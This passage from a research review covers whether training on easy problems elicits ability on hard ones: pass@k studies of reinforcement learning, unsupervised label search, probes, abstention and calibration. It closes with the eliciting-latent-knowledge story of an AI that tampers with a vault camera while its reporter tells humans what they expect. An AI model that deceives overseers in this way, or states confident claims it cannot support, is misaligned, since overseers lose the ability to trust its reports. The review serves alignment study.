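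| Source of the training solutions | Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Fine-tuning on easy problems | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | The same, then reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | Fine-tuning on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | The same, then reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 16.0% |

About 260 of the test problems were hard, so the improvements were roughly seven problems in one case and three in the other. Most of the gain came on easy problems. Reinforcement learning that never used hard problems did almost as well on the hard test problems, scoring 14.1% after the GPT-4 solutions and up to 16.0% after the ChatGPT ones.

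Correct final answers to hard problems did not help either. With the GPT-4 solutions, reinforcement learning on hard problems and their answers reduced accuracy on hard problems to 9.2%. Sun and colleagues chose not to report a ratio like the Supervision Gap Recovered because training on easy problems sometimes beat training on all difficulty levels. A model that seldom solves hard problems gets few rewards to learn from, which may be why these answers did not help.

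None of this shows that the model gained a mathematical method it lacked. Llemma's pre-training included a lot of mathematics, and the solutions for fine-tuning came from stronger models. People or programs labelled only easy problems, but the knowledge for solving the hard ones could have come from pre-training. The hard problems fit best under derivable answers and new combinations.

### Measuring ability by repeated attempts

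Most of the recent debate about whether training adds ability concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model writes a solution to a problem, and a program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. This training has greatly improved models' scores in mathematics and programming. The models may have learned to solve new problems, or they may have become more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally.

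To tell these apart, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model with a 1% success rate will probably fail on any one attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%. If the success rate is zero, more attempts make no difference.

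Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%, because with 256 attempts at each problem it is almost certain to solve both. Training then raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and reduces it to zero on the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@256 falls to 50%.

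Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

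In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a set of difficult competition problems, the original model could solve nearly every problem the trained model could. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but this test covered only two problems.

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, the competition that supplied some of the hardest problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 23% chance of finding the right one in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to problems it rarely got right. For five of the six AIME problems with a clear verdict, at least one solution was sound. They got similar results in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is almost impossible.

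They conclude that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce and does not add new kinds of reasoning. This is elicitation in the sense used here, and it agrees with Li and Liu's analysis, in which training multiplies the probabilities a model already has. Training also seems to leave much latent ability unused. For each of six training methods, the original model's pass@256 was more than 40 points above the trained model's pass@1.

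The comparison has limits. It covers particular models and training runs, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would give a model abilities it lacked at the start. They also note that reinforcement learning has produced new strategies in games such as Go. One correct solution in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Raising a success rate from 1% to 60% matters a great deal in practice, even if it counts as elicitation.

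Distillation gave a different result. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved clearly more problems than the original Qwen model at every number of attempts. So training can extend what a small model can do, at least when a stronger model provides worked solutions.

### What the model saw before reinforcement learning

Nobody knows exactly what Qwen2.5 learned in pre-training, so it is difficult to say whether a skill was new to it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, dealt with this by training 100-million-parameter language models from scratch on artificial word problems. In one problem, the model has to work out the number of animals in a zoo from statements about the animals in other places. A problem's difficulty is the number of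 arithmetic operations its solution requires.

The researchers pre-trained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given many attempts, it could then solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20. They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of the model, each on problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right, which made lucky guesses very unlikely.

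Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems with up to 10 operations, whichever range of problems was used for training. This matches what Yue and colleagues found. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20. With well-chosen training problems, the gains in pass@128 reached 42 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues think differences in pre-training coverage explain much of the dispute. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers thoroughly, so there was little new ability to gain. Other researchers found large gains on artificial tasks that pre-training had hardly covered. On their account, reinforcement learning adds ability when the training problems are at the model's "edge of competence", meaning problems it usually fails but sometimes solves.

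This is because the training method compares the rewards of several solutions to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If all the solutions fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts per problem, a model with a 1% success rate gets at least one correct solution for about 8% of problems, while a model with a success rate of one in a million almost never gets any.

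The result for 15 to 20 operations is easy-to-hard generalization, because the model got no feedback on problems that long. Training also did more than help the model choose among solutions it could already find, since it had almost never found one in 128 attempts. However, the model had already practised the same arithmetic operations in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues describe the task as composing these operations in new ways, but it seems closer to solving a larger maze than to learning a new subject, because the problems all come from the same generator and differ mainly in the number of steps.

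Their second experiment is closer to a case where the model lacks knowledge. The same arithmetic can describe animals in zoos or teachers in schools. The researchers pre-trained models on problems of all lengths in one setting and varied how many very short, two-operation problems they included from a second setting. They then trained every model with reinforcement learning on problems of all lengths in both settings.

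When none or only 0.1% of the pre-training data came from the second setting, the model did not learn to solve problems from that setting. With 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens, so if the percentages refer to amounts of text, 1% is about 100 million tokens, far more than a few examples in a prompt.

So a model that had mastered the reasoning could not transfer it to an unfamiliar setting, even though reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers there. Presumably it almost never produced a correct solution, so it got almost no reward. A large language model has read about many more settings than these small models had, so it would have no trouble with a change from zoos to schools. But it could fail in the same way on a specialist subject whose terms and conventions it has never seen.

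### Learning to combine skills

New combinations lie between these extremes. If f reverses a word and g removes its first letter, then f(g("stone")) is "enot". A model could perform each operation reliably and still fail when it has to do one after the other.

*OMEGA* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning on individual skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%. But models that had mastered two skills separately almost always failed on problems that required both, and the few successes involved closely related skills. On problems that call for a new solution strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

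*Select and Improve* (2026) points to a possible remedy. The researchers built problems in which each part uses the answer to the previous one, with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at a fixed limit. In an invented example with a limit of 7, the first part is to compute 3 × 2 + 1, which is 7 and so becomes 0. The second is to find the number x that makes 2x + 1 equal to that result. The answer is 3, because 2 × 3 + 1 is also 7.

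Some models were fine-tuned on data that included two-part problems, while others were fine-tuned only on the separate skills. Both groups were then trained with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five parts. Only the first group improved, and it improved substantially. Apparently, the models had to learn to combine the skills from examples before reinforcement learning could extend this ability to longer chains.

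The researchers acknowledge that their result is in tension with experiments by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had. One possible explanation is that those models sometimes combined the skills by chance before training, which would have given reinforcement learning something to reward. If so, the outcome of training again depends on whether the success rate starts above zero.

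*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. For example, an assistant that can look up the weather and edit a calendar may not be able to move a picnic to the next dry Saturday. The researchers recommend that developers favour multi-step tasks with checkable results, even though single skills are easier to supervise.

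This matters for supervisors who can label only easy work. If they label only isolated skills, the labels may leave out what the hard task requires. Their chances are much better if they can also label some simple combinations of skills. But *Select and Improve* does not show that such labels are enough on their own, because its models also got rewards on the longer problems.

### Where the missing information came from

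The results can be sorted by what the model needed for the hard problems and where it got it.

| Result | What the hard problems required | Where the model got it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks solved larger mazes | Longer use of a known rule | Solutions to small mazes |
| Transformers improved on their own answers | Longer use of a known rule | Labelled small problems |
| An evaluator trained on easy mathematics helped with hard problems | Familiar steps, sometimes in new combinations | Pre-training, solutions by stronger models and labels on easy problems |
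| Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@256 | Solutions the model could already produce | Pre-training |
| Reinforcement learning extended word problems to 15–20 operations | Longer use of known rules, with some new combinations | Pre-training, and rewards on problems of 11–14 operations |
| Two-part examples led to success on three to five parts | New combinations | The two-part examples, and rewards on the longer problems |
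| Distillation raised pass@k at every number of attempts | Solutions the original model rarely or never produced | A stronger model's solutions |
| Reinforcement learning failed in an unseen setting | Missing knowledge of the setting | Nowhere |

Training clearly built new abilities in some of these experiments. The recurrent networks couldn't solve any mazes before training, but could solve very large ones afterwards. They had lacked a general rule, and small mazes contain all the evidence needed to learn it. Easy examples can therefore supply missing knowledge when the hard problems depend on the same rule as the easy ones. No experiment here shows easy examples supplying a fact or rule that appears only in hard problems.

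Rewards can supply such a fact in principle. If a model keeps guessing the word for "salt" in the language the linguist recorded last month, and a program rewards the correct guess, the model will eventually find the word, and reinforcement learning will make it remember. With 50,000 possible words, this would take about 25,000 guesses on average, even if the model never repeated a guess. The program also needs the linguist's word list to check the guesses, so someone must already have answered the hard question, and the model is learning from a hard label.

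Some checks do not require anyone to know the answer. A program can verify a path through a maze by confirming that every move is legal and the path reaches the exit, run code against tests, or apply the rules of Go to decide who has won. A model can learn something that no person knew from the rewards such checks provide, which is how reinforcement learning could discover new strategies in games. The new information comes from the check, but the model must find a successful attempt before the check can reward it. Without such a check or a known answer, a model trained only on easy questions gets no signal that its answer to a hard one is wrong.

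## What models do when the answer or the intended concept is missing

A model's answer in that position depends partly on what is missing. The model may lack a fact or a method, as with the word for "salt". It may have every concept the task requires but not know which one the user wants, for example when someone asks which of two poems is better but privately prefers poems about the sun. Or the question may have no definite answer, like many questions about gun rights.

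The model gives an answer in each of these cases, so a user who sees only the output can easily confuse them. More information would settle the question about salt, and a clearer instruction would settle the one about poems, but neither would settle the one about gun rights.

### Labels that predict one another

A few labelled examples tell a model which concept to apply. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without them. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pre-trained model can easily predict from one another. It scores a labelled set D as

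U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, D without example i) − I(D),

where P is the probability the model gives to label yᵢ when its prompt contains the other labelled examples, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, the claims to be labelled might be "honesty is more harmless than lying", "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests", and the reverse of each. Labelling all four true would be contradictory. Labelling the honesty claim true and the code claim false would avoid the contradiction, but it would fit no concept the model has, so neither label would help predict the other. The labels that fit the concept of harmlessness for all four claims score best.

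The search usually starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the most likely label under the model given the other labeled examples, fixes any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on.

Llama 3.1 models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 77.0%, compared with 78.1%, at judging solutions to GSM8k problems, and 90.9%, compared with 92.0%, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Without any examples, they had scored 48% on GSM8k and 60% on TruthfulQA.

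Wen and colleagues then designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They had another model write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as better. They asked the model being tested only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model could surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the instruction or the poems suggested that the word mattered.

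In a third test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be the man's. ICM and training on correct labels both reached about 80% accuracy. Five people hired to do the same task averaged 60%. The human average comes from only 100 pairs, but its standard error is about five points, so the model was almost certainly better.

The model acquired this skill without needing demonstrations, probably as a by-product of pre-training, because the next word of a blog post is easier to predict for a model that can tell who is writing. Burns and colleagues had worried that such abilities might be hard to elicit, but this one was not. However, the posts come from a public 2006 collection that includes what the bloggers reported about themselves, so Llama may have read some of them with the answer attached.

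The model had what it needed for both the poems and the blogs. The difference is that "written by a man" names the intended concept, while "better" suggests many ideas about poetry, none of which involves the sun. A few labelled pairs would probably have solved the problem with the poems, which is an advantage of easy labels over no labels. But labels help only if they rule out the other concepts the model might apply, and easy examples may not do that.

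### When another feature stands out more than truth

A feature is salient to a model if the model readily picks it out as the one that separates its examples. Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when truth competes with other salient features. They showed Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to GSM8k problems, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. They then added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature carried no information about which solution was right.

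Their easy-to-hard method was a truth probe trained on labelled statements that compare two numbers. The other methods used no labels. Contrast-consistent search, for instance, looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives confident, opposite scores to "this claim is true" and "this claim is false". Bootstrapped prompting, which is related to ICM but takes less compute, uses the model's predictions from one round as prompt examples in the next.

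| Feature added to one of the two solutions | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Extra punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor did the most damage because agreement with a person is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. However, they did not measure salience independently, and a professor's answer, unlike an exclamation mark, is usually good evidence. A model that follows the professor may be applying a sensible rule to a dataset in which the professor is wrong half the time.

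Training on number comparisons could not have prepared the probe for this, because none of them mentions a professor. Their labels fit "the correct answer" and "the answer an expert would give" equally well.

In another test, the model had to judge statements from a fact-checking website. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly sorted the statements by political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still followed political leaning more closely than the facts. So naming the concept in the prompt was not enough here, although it was for the bloggers' gender. The model may also not have known the facts behind some statements, in which case it could have relied on political leaning instead.

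The researchers combined the labelled number comparisons with unsupervised methods, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. This helped only sometimes.

### Confidence where there is no right answer

For questions without a determinate answer, Canavan and colleagues used the mixture of mathematics solutions and political claims described earlier, this time with Llama 3.1 70B. To measure whether a method kept its extreme truth scores for the mathematics, they calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from variation among the solutions:

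relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²].

Here G stands for the scores on mathematics, P for the scores on political claims, and μ for the average of each group. Suppose correct solutions score 2 and incorrect ones −2, in equal numbers, so Var(G) is 4. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 2/2 = 100%. If half the political claims score 2 and half −2, relative confidence is 2/(2 + 2) = 50%.

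Every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well (AUROC above 0.8). If the two groups have the same average, a value below 60% means that the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. The value can also be low because the averages differ. For example, contrast-consistent search partly separated the examples by source dataset. Bootstrapped prompting came closer to the failure the researchers had in mind, since it both ranked the solutions well and gave confident scores to the political examples.

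A probe trained on correct labels for the solutions and a target of 0.5 for the political claims did much better. The activations therefore contained enough information to produce the desired scores, though a probe could give the political claims 0.5 just by recognizing that they are about politics.

Political value claims are an imperfect stand-in for missing knowledge. A model trained on many arguments about gun rights may lean towards one side, and a high score could reflect that leaning. Its training data contains nothing about the word for "salt". *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (Hager, Zeng and Andrews, 2026) provides some direct evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty differ: training a probe on ambiguous or unanswerable questions did not help it detect when a model lacked knowledge. The results of Canavan and colleagues are therefore good evidence that a method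 can rank answers well without producing sensible confidence, but weak evidence about what it would do when a fact is missing.

### Training a model on facts it does not know

If a model lacks the facts that hard questions require, one might train it on hard questions with their answers. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and questions about people, places and works. To measure the model's knowledge, they put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in total. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right. By this test, 36% of the facts in the dataset were unknown, including the fact that Benedict is in Hubbard County.

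Some of these facts may have been in the model's weights, like the hidden answers in the *Inside-Out* experiments. But even after fine-tuning, the model answered almost none of the unknown test questions, so the "unknown" category seems to identify missing knowledge fairly well.

The researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on facts from one category at a time and tested them on other facts. The table gives accuracy after 50 passes through the training data.

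| Before training, the model's answers to the training questions were | Accuracy on facts it had always got right | Accuracy on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 98.4% | 0.7% |
| Sometimes right as the most likely answer | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| Right only in random samples | 73.5% | 2.2% |
| Never right | 55.8% | 3.2% |

Training on unknown facts hardly helped the model with other unknown facts, and it cost the model many facts it had known. This is what happens to the Supervision Gap Recovered when knowledge is missing. If the untrained model scores zero on the unknown facts, as their definition implies, and training on well-known facts counts as the easy data, the ratio is

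(0.7 − 0) / (3.2 − 0) ≈ 22%.

But the number means very little, because even hard data added only about three points. These facts are also isolated from one another, so learning where Benedict is doesn't help locate another town, whereas learning a missing method might help with every problem that requires it.

The easiest data was not the best for eliciting existing knowledge either. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, a model trained on facts it sometimes got right scored 69.9% on other facts of that kind, compared with 60.1% for a model trained on facts it always got right.

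The damage from unknown facts came late in training. The model learned them much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy fell only as it began to fit them. Across mixtures of known and unknown facts, a simple linear formula predicted test accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 · (unknown examples learned / all examples).

The effect on other types of question was smaller, but learning the locations of unfamiliar towns could still make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

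*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) finds the same loss in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models but explains it differently. As the models learned unknown facts, their accuracy on known facts that were not in the training data fell by about 15 points. To find the cause, the researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

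Teaching the model about 10,000 invented places lowered its accuracy on known facts by 10.3 points when the places had realistic names, but by only 2.1 when they had identifiers instead. With a million invented places, the losses were 39 points and at most four. A habit of guessing should be equally strong in both cases, since the model knew nothing about any of these places. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mostly interfere with stored facts about similar-looking names, so a model taught that Bergadena is in Greece may start to put Milan there too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work consistent with this explanation, which found that newly learned answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

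The experiment does not rule out a habit of guessing, because a habit learned from random identifiers might not transfer to questions about real towns. A habit would also more easily explain the harm to other types of question. Either way, the loss seems avoidable. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, it learned nearly as many new facts and lost only about two points on the old ones.

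### What sets the answer to an unfamiliar question

Neither explanation of this loss covers what a model will answer when it has no relevant knowledge. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it gives the answers it learned to give to unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. A model that cannot connect a training question with its answer can still reduce its errors by learning which answers are common among such questions. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess".

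"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" describes fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two versions of a set of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model trained on the second version answered new questions correctly when the subject was familiar, but as questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C.

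The same method can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when a question is unfamiliar. When the researchers labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", the model gave this reply more often as new questions became less familiar. When they attached the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions, the model used the reply regardless of familiarity. So the model learns when to abstain only if the phrase is paired with questions that are unfamiliar to it.

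Rewards have a similar effect. In one experiment, a right answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 3, and "I don't know" earned 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only if p is above 60%. Models trained this way abstained more on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also lost 3 points, models guessed.

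Reward models behaved the same way. If all the unfamiliar answers in their training data were correct, they tended to rate new unfamiliar answers as correct too. This matters for evaluators like the one Sun and colleagues trained on easy mathematics, because easy training data may contain too few unfamiliar examples to determine how these evaluators rate unfamiliar answers by default.

### Whether "I don't know" carries over to harder questions

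Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". When trained on the real answers, their model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As shares of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%, which is a good trade where mistakes do serious harm.

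The model could not answer half of the questions in this training data, so this is not an example of learning from what the model finds easy. But people could easily check the answers, since anyone can look up where Benedict is. A supervisor can therefore teach a model to abstain without labelling anything that is hard for her, as long as there are still questions that she can check and the model can't answer.

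Hager and colleagues trained probes to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right, using 1,000 simple science and common-sense questions on which every model scored over 90%. They then tested the probes on GPQA, a set of difficult questions written by subject experts, and on MMLU-Pro.

The probes were badly overconfident. On GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B got 24.7% right, about chance for four options. A probe that read the model's activations before it answered had a calibration error of 0.728. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the actual share of right answers, so the probe's average confidence must have been around 97%.

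Hager and colleagues tried to make up for the lack of hard questions by damaging the model. In one method, they randomly switched off parts of the network so that it became unsure of easy questions, then trained a probe on the damaged model and applied it to the original. The table compares the two kinds of probe by AUROC, which measures ranking, on activations taken after the model has answered.

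| Test and model | Model's accuracy | Calibration error: ordinary → damaged | AUROC: ordinary → damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7% | 0.551 → 0.179 | 0.685 → 0.624 |
| GPQA, Phi-4 | 55.1% | 0.399 → 0.237 | 0.591 → 0.574 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 12B | 32.3% | 0.610 → 0.533 | 0.486 → 0.529 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 0.455 → 0.100 | 0.741 → 0.708 |
| MMLU-Pro, Phi-4 | 68.0% | 0.261 → 0.086 | 0.683 → 0.655 |
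| MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 0.406 → 0.274 | 0.732 → 0.694 |

Calibration improved in every row, but ranking got slightly worse in all but one. The new probes generally gave answers a lower probability of being right, but they were no better at picking out the wrong ones. A probe that gave every GPQA answer a 25% chance of being right would be almost perfectly calibrated for Llama but useless for deciding which answers to trust.

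Other recent work suggests that confidence carries over better between similar tasks. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), corrections learned on GSM8k consistently improved calibration on GSMHard, a harder arithmetic set, while those learned on GSMHard generally worsened it on GSM8k. The paper still recommends matching the difficulty of the two sets, because easy questions produce few confident mistakes to learn from. In *CALIBER* (2026), training models to state their confidence on mathematics problems improved calibration on GPQA and trivia questions, though sizeable errors remained.

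*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) had less success. Its confidence probes transferred between datasets that required similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. A probe that can predict when a model will get a long multiplication wrong may therefore be unable to predict which capitals the model doesn't know.

Models can also be overconfident on hard questions for a reason that does not depend on probes. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "hard-easy effect" from psychology, in which people's accuracy falls faster than their confidence as questions get harder. If a model's confidence depends mostly on how familiar a question sounds, hard questions in ordinary wording could produce the same effect.

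Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common training method, may encourage models to guess, because "I don't know" usually earns no more than a wrong answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested many models on questions they should decline to answer and found that this kind of training reduced appropriate abstention. Larger models were no better at abstaining. The test closest to missing knowledge used questions that a model could not answer because its training data ended too early. On those questions, models that were more accurate elsewhere tended to abstain less. Models also had persistent difficulty with questions that contained false assumptions or had no agreed answer. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

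A model may abstain for reasons other than lacking the answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option to decline, and argues that an internal sense of confidence influences whether they decline. All the questions had correct answers, although the prompt warned that some might not. But *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models also choose "Unknown" because of how a prompt presents the task. A supervisor who wants to know what a model lacks should therefore present the task in several ways.

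Asking a model the same problem in several ways can also provide a warning, without any labels, that the problem is hard. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models seven versions of each competition mathematics problem, including a Chinese translation and a dialogue. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of other models that failed it. Disagreement among a model's seven answers correlated with difficulty at about 0.55, compared with about 0.25 for the model's average uncertainty in its choice of words. The relationship between disagreement and difficulty held even for problems the model had solved correctly.

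Unstable answers are therefore a useful sign of difficulty, but stable answers are a less reliable sign that the model knows the answer. A model that doesn't know a language's word for "salt" might use the word from a neighbouring language and give the same wrong answer every time.

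## What alignment needs from generalization to unfamiliar tasks

Alignment researchers worry less about a model that invents a word for "salt" than about one that knows something important and doesn't report it. This suggests an argument that alignment doesn't require generalization beyond a model's knowledge. A model that doesn't know how to design a virus can't design one, so nobody has to oversee its designs. If it does know how, the knowledge is there to elicit. So oversight only has to cover what the model knows.

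Burns and colleagues think a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked. Hase's aim of eliciting what a model may already know fits this argument.

### Whether a model that can act also knows the risks

The argument assumes that a model can't do serious harm without the relevant knowledge, that a model able to do something also knows what is dangerous about it, and that training can get the model to report this.

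Some kinds of harm require knowledge, such as deceiving an auditor for months, so ignorance prevents them. But a model can also cause an accident because it doesn't know something, for example by recommending two drugs without knowing that they interact. Eliciting everything the model knows wouldn't reveal the interaction. It would help if the model admitted that it hadn't checked, so models' overconfidence on hard questions matters for safety as well as accuracy. Developers can catch many such accidents by ordinary testing if somebody knows which drugs interact.

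A proof by Richens and Everitt gives some support to the idea that capable models know the risks of what they do. The proof, cited in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), is about agents that are "robustly capable", meaning that they do as well as possible however their circumstances change. It shows that such an agent must have learned how causes and effects work in its environment. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from a station's reports, then learns that the wind gauge has jammed at zero. A robustly capable model stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements, which requires it to distinguish the wind from the gauge's reading.

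No real model does as well as possible in all circumstances, though. A model can write code that usually works by following familiar patterns, without representing the security hole it has created. It can learn how to raise a factory's output without learning what the extra waste does to a river. The assumption becomes more plausible as models improve, and very capable models will be the hardest for people to oversee. So the bigger doubts are about when a model acquires its knowledge and whether training can get it to report that knowledge.

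### Knowledge that comes after the honesty training

A model can keep learning after developers train it to be honest. It may reason about a problem for hours, search the web, run experiments, or go through further training. Its honesty must then extend to things that nobody, including the model, knew at the time of the honesty training.

The discovery of Neptune, which Friedl and colleagues use as an example, shows how this can happen. Astronomers had inferred the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but none had knowingly observed it. In September 1846 Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected the predicted position by one degree. A model with a new instrument is like Galle, and its supervisors are like astronomers without a telescope. The supervisors want the model to report honestly on something they could not have included in its training.

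In a current example from mathematics, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. The same fixed procedure produced most of them, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claims including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in theoretical computer science, and a solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s.

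For many of the proofs, OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company says that some of the proofs without a Lean version could contain errors. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings. Experts can take months or years to review a major result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published in August, had few enough results for people to read. If a specialist needed two weeks for each of the 722 manuscripts in the October release, the work would take about 28 years.

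Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. For the other proofs, reviewers would benefit greatly if the model told them honestly which step it is least sure of, or whether it checked that a theorem it cites applies. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier attempt at ten research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

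If the October results are correct, they are derivable answers or new combinations, as defined earlier. But the model reached them during the evaluation, so its earlier training could not have included labels for them. Elicitation is still the right aim here, provided it also works on knowledge the model has only just acquired.

Further training can also change the model's honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model to make claims it cannot support, and proposes a way to check a reward for this problem before training. It tested small open models on an artificial task, a programming task and grade-school mathematics, but did not test larger models or open-ended tasks. *AbstentionBench* had already found that this kind of training made models less likely to decline questions. Developers therefore have good reason to test a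 model's honesty again after each round of training.

### Two reporters that agree on every easy question

Even if a model has the relevant knowledge, labels on easy questions may not be enough to make it report that knowledge. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

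The system's predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce video that looks good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone.

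The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in complicated ones. This strategy relies on easy-to-hard generalization, and is the first that Christiano and colleagues consider.

The training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A human simulator instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

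Suppose the owners collect 1,000 easy cases.

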